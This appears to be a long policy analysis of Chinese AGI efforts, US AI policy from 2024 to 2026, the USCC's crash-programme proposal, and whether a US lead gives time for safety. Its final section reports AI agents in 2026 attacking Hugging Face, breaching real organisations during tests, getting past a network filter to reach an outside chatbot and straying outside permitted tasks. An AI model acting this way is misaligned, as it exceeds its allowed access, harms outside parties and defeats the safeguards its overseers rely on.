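Published spending figures do not separate money for AGI from money for AI in general, so they can only show how large an AGI programme might be. ChinaTalk reports the Chinese funding commitments of early 2025, and *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a USCC staff paper, compares Chinese and US companies.

| Who | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, state-owned | $140 billion over five years from 2025 | Loans, bonds, insurance and shares for the whole AI industry |
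| Third national chip fund | $47 billion | Chip manufacturing |
| Alibaba, private | $52 billion over three years from 2025 | Cloud computing and AI hardware |
| China's major cloud companies | Less than $40 billion in 2025 | Capital spending on AI |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google | At least $350 billion in 2025 | Capital spending on AI |

American companies spend far more than Chinese ones, though the exact gap is uncertain. Bank of America estimates Chinese capital spending for 2025 at $98 billion, which would reduce the American advantage from about nine to one to less than four to one. Luong cites a forecast that Chinese spending would stay flat in 2026, while the four American companies announced plans to spend $650 billion that year, according to Brookings.

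The state-owned Bank of China alone promised more than the original Manhattan Project cost, which was tens of billions in today's dollars. But companies would have to repay most of the bank's money or earn a return on it, and it also covered robotics, new materials and low-altitude aircraft. The Manhattan Project spent nearly everything on one product, and that concentration is a better sign of a crash programme than total cost.

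China had not concentrated its chips either. It added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many smaller data centres. In Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where local governments offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, data centres were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity. Supporters of the race view reply that export controls kept the best chips out of China, and that Chinese companies would otherwise have built large clusters. Some probably would have, but a government that believed AGI was close could still have moved the chips it had into one place.

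The 2026 plan may mark a change, since it mentions building "ultra-large" computing clusters. It also calls for a national network to send work to idle data centres, which Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in the DigiChina forum, explains as a way to get more out of hardware China already has. If the state began reserving the new clusters for one or two laboratories, that would be much better evidence of a race than another mention of general AI.

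By the same test, the American government was not racing in November 2024, because it had no AGI programme either. The American effort was private. The spending figures fit well with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that US companies were racing to AGI while China was not.

### What Chinese leaders expected from a lead

Chinese leaders often describe AI as a contest between countries. In 2018 Xi called it a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technology, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and gain the advantage. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". He also thought the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, a common term for human-level AI.

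Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who runs the Party's commission on science and technology, drew the opposite lesson from the rivalry, saying that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". He may have wanted to calm foreign governments, so his words are weaker evidence than instructions to Chinese officials would be. Neither he nor Gao mentioned the American Manhattan Project proposal in these remarks, so they don't show whether it alarmed anyone in Beijing.

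None of these statements describes anything like Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage. They are closer to the goal of the American commission of 2021, which wanted to lead in AI as a whole. According to *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), from the China newsletter High Capacity, Chinese policymakers do not seem focused on a race to AGI, although technology leaders talk about AGI openly. The Jamestown Foundation article calls Xi's April 2025 session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as an attainable goal, because the session came soon after R1. But none of the remarks it quotes from the session uses the term, which the Politburo had used in 2023.

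China's rules for chatbots also suggest its leaders were not in a great hurry. Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE bot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence before opening it to the public. Such rules are hard to reconcile with racing as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, and the two did not think a race was under way in 2025. However, the rules delayed product releases and did not stop anyone from training a more powerful model in private.

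### The commission's March 2026 paper

Sixteen months after the USCC proposed a crash programme, one of its analysts, Ngor Luong, described a different Chinese strategy in *Two Loops*. It is a staff paper and does not necessarily represent the views of the twelve commissioners. Luong distinguishes AGI, as the commission defined it in 2024, from China's "general AI", which she says is meant for goals such as raising manufacturing productivity and does not have to rival human intelligence.

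In Luong's first loop, which is digital, Chinese companies publish their models' weights, developers around the world download and improve them, and the companies learn from the improvements. By August 2025 Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The second loop is in factories. In one Guangdong plant, AI trained on camera images improved quality checks and cut equipment repairs by 20%. Using such systems produces data that can't be collected from the internet and that improve the next system. This work mostly needs small models, so American chip controls do little to stop it.

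The strategy has had mixed results. American models still received 93% of visits to the leading chatbot sites in August 2025, and a Microsoft study put AI use at 16% in China and 28% in the United States, though its Chinese data were more limited. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist quoted by Trivium China, thinks China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them through ordinary businesses, which would mean that Beijing's strategy relies on something China does poorly.

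Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has had to adopt it because of the chip controls. If Chinese companies concentrate on small models only because they lack chips, better access to chips might lead them to race for AGI. If the government cares most about factories, extra chips would mainly be used to run AI more widely. Robin Li thought China could not match Google's and OpenAI's investment in training but was closer to the applications, which fits both explanations.

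She still thinks Chinese AGI research deserves attention. She reports that many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from robots and other systems that act in the physical world, and that state policy supports this route. She worries that American companies are betting on one path, training ever larger language models. But she thinks the main danger is that Chinese systems will become the world's default technology, which a secret American project to build AGI first would do little to prevent.

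### Why analysts disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "race". Hannas and colleagues ask whether China intends to build AGI and find state institutes that say it does. ChinaTalk asks whether leaders and investors expect AGI within years, and concludes that the sceptic has the better case, especially about government policy. Both can be right, because a country may want AGI eventually and fund several ways of reaching it without arranging its policy around getting there first.

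The analysts also give weight to different sources. The Jamestown Foundation article and Hannas and colleagues rely heavily on sources from cities and research institutes, which have a reason to use ambitious language because it attracts money. Trivium China gives more weight to national directives, which set priorities for everyone else. An earlier study by CSET, the Georgetown centre where Hannas works, found that most Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 were about routine applications, but a significant number concerned technologies that might lead to AGI. This supports the view that Chinese AGI research is real, but also shows that it was a minority interest.

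Even specialists disagree about how to translate the Chinese term. Luong, citing a 2022 study led by Hannas, says it does not equate AI with human intelligence. But in 2025 Hannas and colleagues defined AGI as intelligence that matches or exceeds human skills at most cognitive operations, and used the term for the Wuhan projects. The Wuhan researchers describe their own work ambitiously enough to justify this, but the Politburo may not mean the same thing when it uses the Chinese term.

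One substantive disagreement is whether physical experience is a better route to AGI than huge amounts of computing. If it is, a serious Chinese programme could look small and cheap, and the spending figures would be misleading. Nobody can rule this out. But a government that wanted to win a race would normally also fund the most promising known method, and by 2025 most of the visible progress had come from large models.

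### What public documents cannot show

A secret Chinese AGI programme might exist. Trivium China thinks China is very likely doing advanced AI research for military purposes, and the armed forces would not describe it in a five-year plan. Public evidence could still help detect a large secret programme, because such a programme would need scarce chips and well-known scientists, and its use of both would probably leave traces. It would be much less help in finding a small group of researchers inside an existing laboratory.

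Policy can also change faster than five-year plans do. When Mark Zuckerberg promoted the metaverse, Chinese officials adopted the word within a year, although their policies were mostly about industrial uses of virtual reality. In August 2025 Trivium China thought something similar might happen with AGI, partly because Beijing would not want to be caught unprepared if the United States pursued it loudly. Seven months later the term was in the five-year plan. This is consistent with the worry that American talk could change Chinese policy, but equally consistent with officials following a fashion.

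### November 2024 and late 2026

The public evidence as of November 2024 does not support Helberg's claim that China was racing to build AGI. Some Chinese companies wanted AGI, and the state funded a few institutes that were working on it. But China's chips were scattered and its AI founders were short of money, which I would not expect if the government were racing. No senior leader had publicly said that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. The commissioners could fairly have warned that China might start racing, but that would be a reason to improve intelligence before starting a crash programme.

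By late 2026 the evidence is more mixed. AGI is now a stated aim of DeepSeek and Alibaba, companies that matter to the Chinese government. The five-year plan includes exploring it, and planners are considering very large computing clusters. Beijing has also agreed to talks with Washington on advanced AI. The main documents date from the spring, so they may miss a more recent change. They suggest that China is competing for leadership in AI and keeping AGI open as an option, while still putting most of its effort into applications. They do not show a national crash programme. A decision to give one laboratory a large share of the country's best chips would be a good reason to revise that judgment.

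## What can be traced from the essays and the commission to US policy

Between June 2024 and December 2026, two American administrations issued a long series of orders, plans and rules on AI, many of which described AI development as a race. US officials had already talked about AI this way for years, so a policy may resemble Aschenbrenner's essays or the USCC's proposal without having been influenced by them.

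### Grading a claim of influence

Evidence that a text changed a policy comes in four grades, from strong to weak:

- Named: a policy document cites the text or its author.
- Acknowledged: an official says that the text changed their mind or led to a decision.
- Matching: a specific request from the text reappears in the policy.
- Timing: the policy came after the text and has the same general theme.

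A match between a proposal and a later policy is stronger evidence of influence when few other people were asking for the same thing. Nearly everyone who spoke about AI in Washington wanted the United States to lead, but hardly anyone except the commissioners had asked for a DX rating. Even when officials name a source, it may not have influenced them, because they like to quote people who already agree with them. If officials started work on a measure before a text came out, the text can have changed only the details.

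### Who read the essays

In September 2024 Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* to her followers on X. She had advised her father in his first term but took no post in his second, so her recommendation shows little more than that the essays had reached the next president's family.

Investors responded more clearly than officials did. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Aschenbrenner's fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned about 6%. The fund's filings listed roughly $250 million of US holdings at the end of 2024 and more than $5 billion a year later, though such filings count options at well above what the fund paid for them. These investors were betting on chips and electricity, the part of his argument with the best evidence, and that bet does not require believing that the United States must beat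 China to superintelligence.

The clearest written credit to Aschenbrenner's essays is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). It states that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence "for years", and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with the essays. It also cites the commission's proposal as a sign of growing support. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on the dangers of AI, but they had no power to make policy.

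The credit is also for spreading an idea, not inventing it. The brothers had worried about AI and national security since 2020, after conversations with friends at OpenAI. They published in April 2025 after twelve months of work, so they must have started about two months before the essays appeared. Aschenbrenner probably made it easier for them to find an audience.

Harris and Harris thought the American lead was largely an illusion. They believed Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, so an American advance might strengthen China before it strengthened the US government. They advised starting on security at once, whether or not the country launched a national project, because a secure data centre takes years to build. They also reported visiting dozens of congressional offices to find out how far opinion would have to move before Congress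 accepted such a project. That suggests that five months after the commission's report, Congress was not close to accepting one.

The best example of a senior official discussing this kind of writing is Vice President JD Vance's May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which the United States and China race to superintelligence. He worried that if the United States paused, China might not. He did not say that the scenario had changed his mind, and no official has publicly said that Aschenbrenner's essays changed theirs.

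### The draft order of July 2024

On 16 July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an executive order on AI. It would have launched a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, reviewed regulations the drafters thought burdensome, and set up industry-led bodies to test AI models and protect them from foreign governments. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, was involved in some of the work but said the draft was not its official position.

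The drafters could have read Aschenbrenner's essays, which had been out for six weeks, but nothing in the report suggests that they had. They wanted several military projects, while he wanted a single project to build superintelligence. The draft matters more for judging the commission's influence, because it shows that people around Trump were already using the Manhattan Project as a model for AI four months before the commissioners published. His officials therefore did not need to get the comparison from the commission. Jake Sullivan had also compared chip spending to the Manhattan Project in 2022.

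### Biden's last measures

In a national security memorandum on AI signed on 24 October 2024, President Biden told intelligence agencies to treat foreign spying on American AI companies as a priority and to share what they learned with the companies. He also gave the government's AI Safety Institute the job of testing advanced models with their developers' consent. The concern about spying matches Aschenbrenner's, but Biden had ordered the memorandum in October 2023, seven months before the essays came out. RAND researchers had also published a long study of how to protect model weights shortly before the essays appeared. The essays may have made the subject seem more urgent to some of the drafters, but they did not cause the memorandum, which set no goal of building AGI.

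In January 2025, a week before leaving office, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three federal sites where companies could build large AI data centres at their own expense. The order came two months after the commission's report and dealt with a problem Helberg had raised in public, but timing is its only link to the commission. The White House had been working on data centres with the industry since at least September 2024, when it met company leaders, including Altman and Amodei.

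### Dominance and the "next Manhattan Project"

On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered his staff to write an action plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order mentions neither China nor AGI. It also continued undoing Biden's main AI order, as the Republican platform had promised in July 2024.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright came closer to the commissioners' language. On a visit to Oak Ridge with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in February 2025, he said the country was at the start of a new Manhattan Project. In April he called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" as he announced 16 federal sites that might hold data centres. The department later chose four, including Oak Ridge.

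Wright's phrase matches the commission's, but under his policy companies would build on public land, own the data centres and sell their services to anyone, which is not what the commission proposed. The comparison to the Manhattan Project was also an obvious one for him, since his department grew out of the project and he was standing in a place it had built.

The July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, contains more than 90 recommendations, covering building permits, exports, government use of AI and research on how to control AI systems, but it does not set AGI as a goal. One recommendation looks a little like a DX rating. Under it, the Defense Department would make agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency. The commission wanted nearly the reverse, a DX rating that would have given AI developers priority with their suppliers in peacetime.

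The officials in charge of AI policy also rejected the theory behind a crash programme. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a "rapid take-off" to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models were performing at similar levels and no company was pulling away. He and his colleagues often described winning in terms of market share, with as much of the world as possible using American chips and models.

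The Trump administration's chip policy followed from this. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, then let the sales resume that summer, and in December Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200. Officials who believed that a lead of a few months in AGI could decide the balance of power would be very unlikely to allow these sales. The approvals are the best single piece of evidence that Aschenbrenner's argument had not persuaded the White House, whatever language it used.

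### The Genesis Mission

Trump's order of 24 November 2025 looks most like the commission's proposal. It launched the Genesis Mission, which it described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and as part of a race for technological dominance. The order told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train AI models on them and use the models to speed up research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one.

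The mission therefore uses AI to advance science and does not aim to build AGI. The order made the work depend on separate funding from Congress. The nearest precedents are the department's supercomputing programmes, and department officials had been planning to use AI across the national laboratories since before 2024.

A year after the commission asked for a national effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, the president announced one. That comparison is the only distinctive feature the two share, and Trump's allies used it before the commission did. Governments rarely adopt a proposal whole, so the differences don't rule out the commission's influence. But I think it mainly affected the timing, and it may also have made the comparison slightly more respectable.

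### AGI in the defence authorization act

Congress put the term AGI into law in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act requires the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study which technologies might lead to AGI, what rival countries are doing to reach it, and how people could override such systems. It must report to Congress early in 2027.

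The defence committee on AGI is a modest sign that the subject had become respectable, since such a committee might have seemed eccentric two years earlier. The essays and the commission probably contributed to this change, as did three years of rapid progress by the AI companies, but public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. The commissioners had asked Congress to fund AGI, but Congress instead asked the Pentagon to study it. Congress's questions about human control are also closer to the critics' concerns than to the commission's.

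A Senate bill from September 2025 came closer to Aschenbrenner's proposals. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test the most advanced AI systems and give Congress options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. They presented the bill as a way to protect the public from AI companies, so fear of China may have had little to do with it. Congress did not pass it that year.

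### The commission's three requests

| Request in November 2024 | What had happened by December 2026 | Best evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Set up and fund a programme to acquire AGI | No public programme. The Genesis Mission applies AI to science | Timing, with a comparison that others had already made |
| Give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority for AI, cloud and data-centre companies | No public sign of a new authority. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Timing |
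| Have the defense secretary give AI a DX rating | No public sign of a rating. The 2025 action plan recommended priority access to computers in an emergency | Timing |

The Pentagon's four agreements fell far short of the commission's proposal. Together they were worth at most $800 million, about a thousandth of what four large technology companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. That was enough to buy useful software but too little to let the government direct the industry.

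In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, against it because the company refused to lift its limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about who decides how the military uses an existing product, not about reaching AGI first.

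A secret programme could exist, and the public record is least reliable on this point. But the commission proposed contracts with the industry's largest companies and priority over other buyers, which would be hard to hide from the buyers who had to wait.

### What the commission asked for next

The commissioners did not publicly repeat the request. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contains 28 items, and the published ones include no AGI programme. The eighth item, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified, so the commissioners may have repeated the idea there. But there is no obvious reason to classify a proposal they had made openly a year before.

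The new crash programme was in quantum computing. The commissioners wanted a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030, with significant funding and a new institute for quantum software, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with this. They said they presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers that could break codes, and was hiding its best work. Kuiken had defended the AGI proposal similarly, by assuming a surprise without waiting for proof. The presumption is more reasonable for quantum computing, because a code-breaking machine has a defined purpose and an obvious value to the first spy agency that gets one. But the argument moved quickly from AGI to quantum computing, which suggests that it reflects rivalry with China more than anything about AGI.

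The USCC also used parts of the Manhattan Project's method in other recommendations. One is for a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would run, like the wartime plants in Tennessee and Washington state. Another would expand the government's powers of industrial mobilisation for manufacturing in general.

The commissioners' proposals on AI itself concentrated on chips. They wanted tracking technology in controlled chips, and a system under which Chinese customers could rent the most powerful ones through the cloud but not buy them. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers were and report suspicious use.

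In the 2025 list, the commissioners recalled that Congress had adopted many of their 2017 recommendations on foreign investment in a 2018 law. Anyone can check this claim of influence by comparing the specific recommendations with the law. The commissioners made no similar claim for AGI.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, devotes one chapter to China's use of data and another to its efforts to control every layer of AI, from chips to model weights. By then Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI proposal to Axios, were the commission's chair and vice chair. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report's 30 recommendations, mentions no AGI programme. The summary may omit some details, but it would be unlikely to leave out a proposal for another Manhattan Project.

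The AI recommendations that Radio Free Asia describes are defensive:

- Anyone using a Chinese open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, in critical infrastructure, national security work or with sensitive personal data would need an independent security assessment and a permit that expires.
- Companies would have to disclose more about where their models come from.
- Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity that American buyers needed.

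In the last of these, the commission took up an idea that others had already developed and asked Congress to make it permanent. Senators had pushed a similar rule in 2025 as the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators dropped it from the defence authorization act that December. The following month the Commerce Department included a supply condition of this kind in its rule on H200 sales.

Kuiken, the commissioner who had raised AGI in 2024, had also changed his emphasis. In August 2026 he told Reuters that a national data strategy was "our most important recommendation", according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese article that relays the interview. He was presenting a report on data at the time, which may partly explain the emphasis.

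Chinese officials seem to take the commission more seriously than Congress does. Kuiken led the commission's first delegation to China in seven years that July and complained that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, told Reuters that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. If so, its proposals could worry people in Beijing even when Washington does not adopt them, which is how race talk does harm according to the signalling argument.

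### Helberg in government

People can carry ideas into government without leaving a trace in any document, and Jacob Helberg is the obvious example. In December 2024, a few weeks after the commission's report came out, Trump chose him to be under secretary of state for economic affairs. The Senate confirmed him in October 2025. That December he launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that agreed to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel were among those involved.

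This is a stronger link than matching wording, because one of the people behind the recommendation was now making policy. But Pax Silica is closer to the first step of Amodei's entente strategy, in which a coalition secures its supply of chips, and is not an AGI programme. Unlike Amodei's coalition of democracies, it includes the United Arab Emirates. Helberg had also published a book on technological conflict with China in 2021, three years before the report. His career is evidence that the same people shaped the views of both the commission and the administration, which explains why the two sound alike without either causing the other.

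### Other causes

Four other influences explain more of the record than the essays or the commission do.

Export controls began in 2022, before the essays and the commission's proposal, and set the terms for most later arguments. Trump's officials eased or tightened an existing policy. In November 2026, the Commerce Department closed a gap that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in other countries. The USCC had noted the problem in 2024 and proposed supervised renting in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council and says it came just after the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and leaks about a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), relaying CNBC, adds that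 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and members of Congress had criticised the Commerce Department for doing too little. The commission was one of many influences on the rule, and the scandal probably mattered more than any of them.

DeepSeek affected the mood more than either text. Trump called its R1 model a "wake-up call" within a week of its release, and OpenAI was citing it to the White House by March. The fear that followed, that cheap Chinese models would spread through the American economy, had become a separate concern by late 2026. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) staff reported that Chinese models were already widely used, mainly because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. The chairmen compared them with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American carriers kept buying despite official warnings. Their first set of recommendations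 is about building an American alternative, which requires good, affordable open models that a secret project would not supply.

The evidence that company lobbying influenced policy is stronger than the evidence for Aschenbrenner or the USCC. In March 2025 OpenAI made requests on state laws, exports and copyright, in a process that had formally asked for proposals. In July the action plan discouraged federal agencies from sending AI money to states with burdensome rules, and Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI. He also said at the launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they learned from. In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. These positions matched specific requests by OpenAI, but it was not alone in wanting them, and many Republicans disliked state AI laws anyway. Altman's 2024 article, which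 had called for infrastructure and "commercial diplomacy", also resembles the resulting policy more than Aschenbrenner's essays or the USCC's proposal do.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had more measurable success than the USCC. It published its proposals as draft legislation, and Congress put several of them into the defence authorization act for 2021. The commission's former members and staff then went into government, companies and think tanks. The USCC gave Congress one short recommendation on AGI and had nobody to follow it up, so its smaller effect is not surprising.

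The essays may still have had an influence that this scale cannot detect. By December 2026, Rhodium Group thought the basic question in the dispute over chips was whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leader a decisive advantage. That is the second step of Aschenbrenner's argument, but the analysts associate it with Anthropic and "many tech hawks" and do not mention him. Ideas often spread without credit, so the essays may have influenced the debate, but Anthropic, whose business depends on the same question, may also have arrived at the idea independently.

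### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the record

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would become "somber" around 2026 or 2027, as officials came to understand what AI could do, and that the government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner's prediction that the national security state would get involved in AI has partly come true, since an intelligence chief now oversees AI companies. In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to a White House fact sheet. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super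 Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force started work that month with a 120-day deadline and told the laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

Other parts fit less well. He had thought Chinese spies or biological weapons were the likely trigger, but the incidents that most alarmed people in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, involved American systems acting outside their limits. Trump was still promising never to "stifle" AI. The public also had other worries. Rhodium Group describes the Democrats' sweep of the November elections as partly a backlash against data centres and the influence of large technology companies. Neither concern would make it easier to spend trillions on merging those companies.

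The second prediction had not come true by December 2026, though it had two years left. The Super Intelligence Force builds nothing. Trump said it would consult consumer groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. The companies remained competitors under a voluntary accord and were to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). There was no public sign of a secure national site, a merged laboratory or a large appropriation. Because Aschenbrenner expected a slow start and then a sudden rush, two quiet years are only weak evidence against his forecast. For the same reason, it could seem plausible right up to its deadline.

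### A forecast that argues for its own fulfilment

Aschenbrenner wrote both that a government AGI project was inevitable and that officials should start one early. If officials started one because they had read his essays, his forecast would come true, but that would not show the project had been inevitable.

How much the essays could matter depends on whether a project would happen without them. Suppose one person thinks a project by 2028 is inevitable and gives it a 90% chance whatever anyone writes. Another thinks it is optional and gives it a 20% chance if nobody argues for it and a 50% chance if influential essays do.

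| | Essays had no influence | Essays were influential |
|---|---|---|
| A project appears | 4.5 to 1 for "inevitable" (90 against 20) | 1.8 to 1 for "inevitable" (90 against 50) |
| No project appears | 8 to 1 for "optional" (80 against 10) | 5 to 1 for "optional" (50 against 10) |

If the US government starts an AGI project, that will be weaker evidence that the project was inevitable the more Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays influenced the decision. If no project appears by the end of 2028, that will be strong evidence against inevitability whether or not he had influence, so the absence of a project is the better test of his claim. His supporters could say that the government failed to listen, but if it could fail to listen, the project was not inevitable.

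His prediction that American laboratories would soon leak their breakthroughs to China has the opposite problem. If the essays led companies to improve their security and this prevented the leaks, the prediction would look wrong because companies had acted on it.

The fairest way to judge the essayist's predictions is to separate those he could influence from those he could not. His record is good on the growth of computing power and the rise in test scores, which depended very little on his writing. He was trying to change government action, so the reasons officials give for it matter as much as the dates. If a project does begin, memoirs and declassified papers may eventually show whether anyone involved in the decision had read him.

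## Has a US lead bought time for safety?

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it could use part of that time for safety. This argument does not depend on whether a government project appears by 2028. In 2026 American companies were ahead of Chinese ones, and that summer some of them lost control of their own systems during tests. If a lead makes a country more willing to slow down, the effect should have begun to show.

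### The size of the lead

Researchers usually measure the gap in months, counting the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that matches it. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay that compares several estimates. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The essay therefore puts the true lead at about two months longer. The two-month figure is a personal estimate, though the correction is probably in the right direction.

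In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured a narrower gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases this range on two tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that the researchers thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. The other Chinese model tested, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated attack it did worse than an American model seven months older, which had not been the best of its time.

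AISI compared models that anyone can download with models that companies keep to themselves, and only at hacking, so its figure does not measure the gap between the two countries. A Chinese company could have a better model that it has not published. GLM-5.2 caught up with the American models of February, but Chinese companies might need much longer than four months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart gives some support to this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

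All of these estimates are well under two years. The six-month stop Aschenbrenner had in mind would have used up most of the American lead in 2026, or all of it on the lowest estimates.

The US lead is smaller than its advantage in computing power would predict, partly because Chinese companies learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation. The evidence for that share is thin, and the Institute relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with R1.

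If the Institute's numbers are right, each doubling of the US computing advantage adds a little over three months to its lead. A two-year lead would therefore require the United States to have roughly 170 times as much computing power as China, even if it stopped all copying. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that the lead Aschenbrenner thought necessary for safety would require far tighter chip controls than any the United States has tried.

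### Anthropic's condition for a pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published set of rules on what safeguards it needs as its models become more dangerous. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, drops that promise for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

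The new policy turns Aschenbrenner's reasoning into a company rule that a developer slows down only if its lead is large enough. Anthropic's promise to pause used to depend on how dangerous its models were, and now also depends on how close its competitors are. It therefore has no duty to pause in a close race, which is when Aschenbrenner expected the danger to be greatest.

American AI companies also compete with each other. The newsletter writer Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier. A seven-month US lead over China does not give either company a significant lead over the other. As long as they compete, the United States can have a comfortable lead that no single company can use to take more time on safety. This was one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting to merge the companies.

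Anthropic's change is defensible. If a careful company stops and less careful ones continue, the world gains little safety, and the careful company loses its influence over the others. But every company can say this about its rivals, so it is a better argument for a common rule than for each company to keep going.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August pauses, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's pauses, and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports OpenAI's broader pause in September. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for successful attempts.

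| Company and month | What it stopped | What had gone wrong | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same attack, and doubts about the hacking ability of its next model, GPT-6 Astra | Until 28 August |
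| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests by outside evaluators, and riskier training exercises | Its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | No end date announced |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks in internal tests | Shelved |

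The Associated Press instead linked the broad September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

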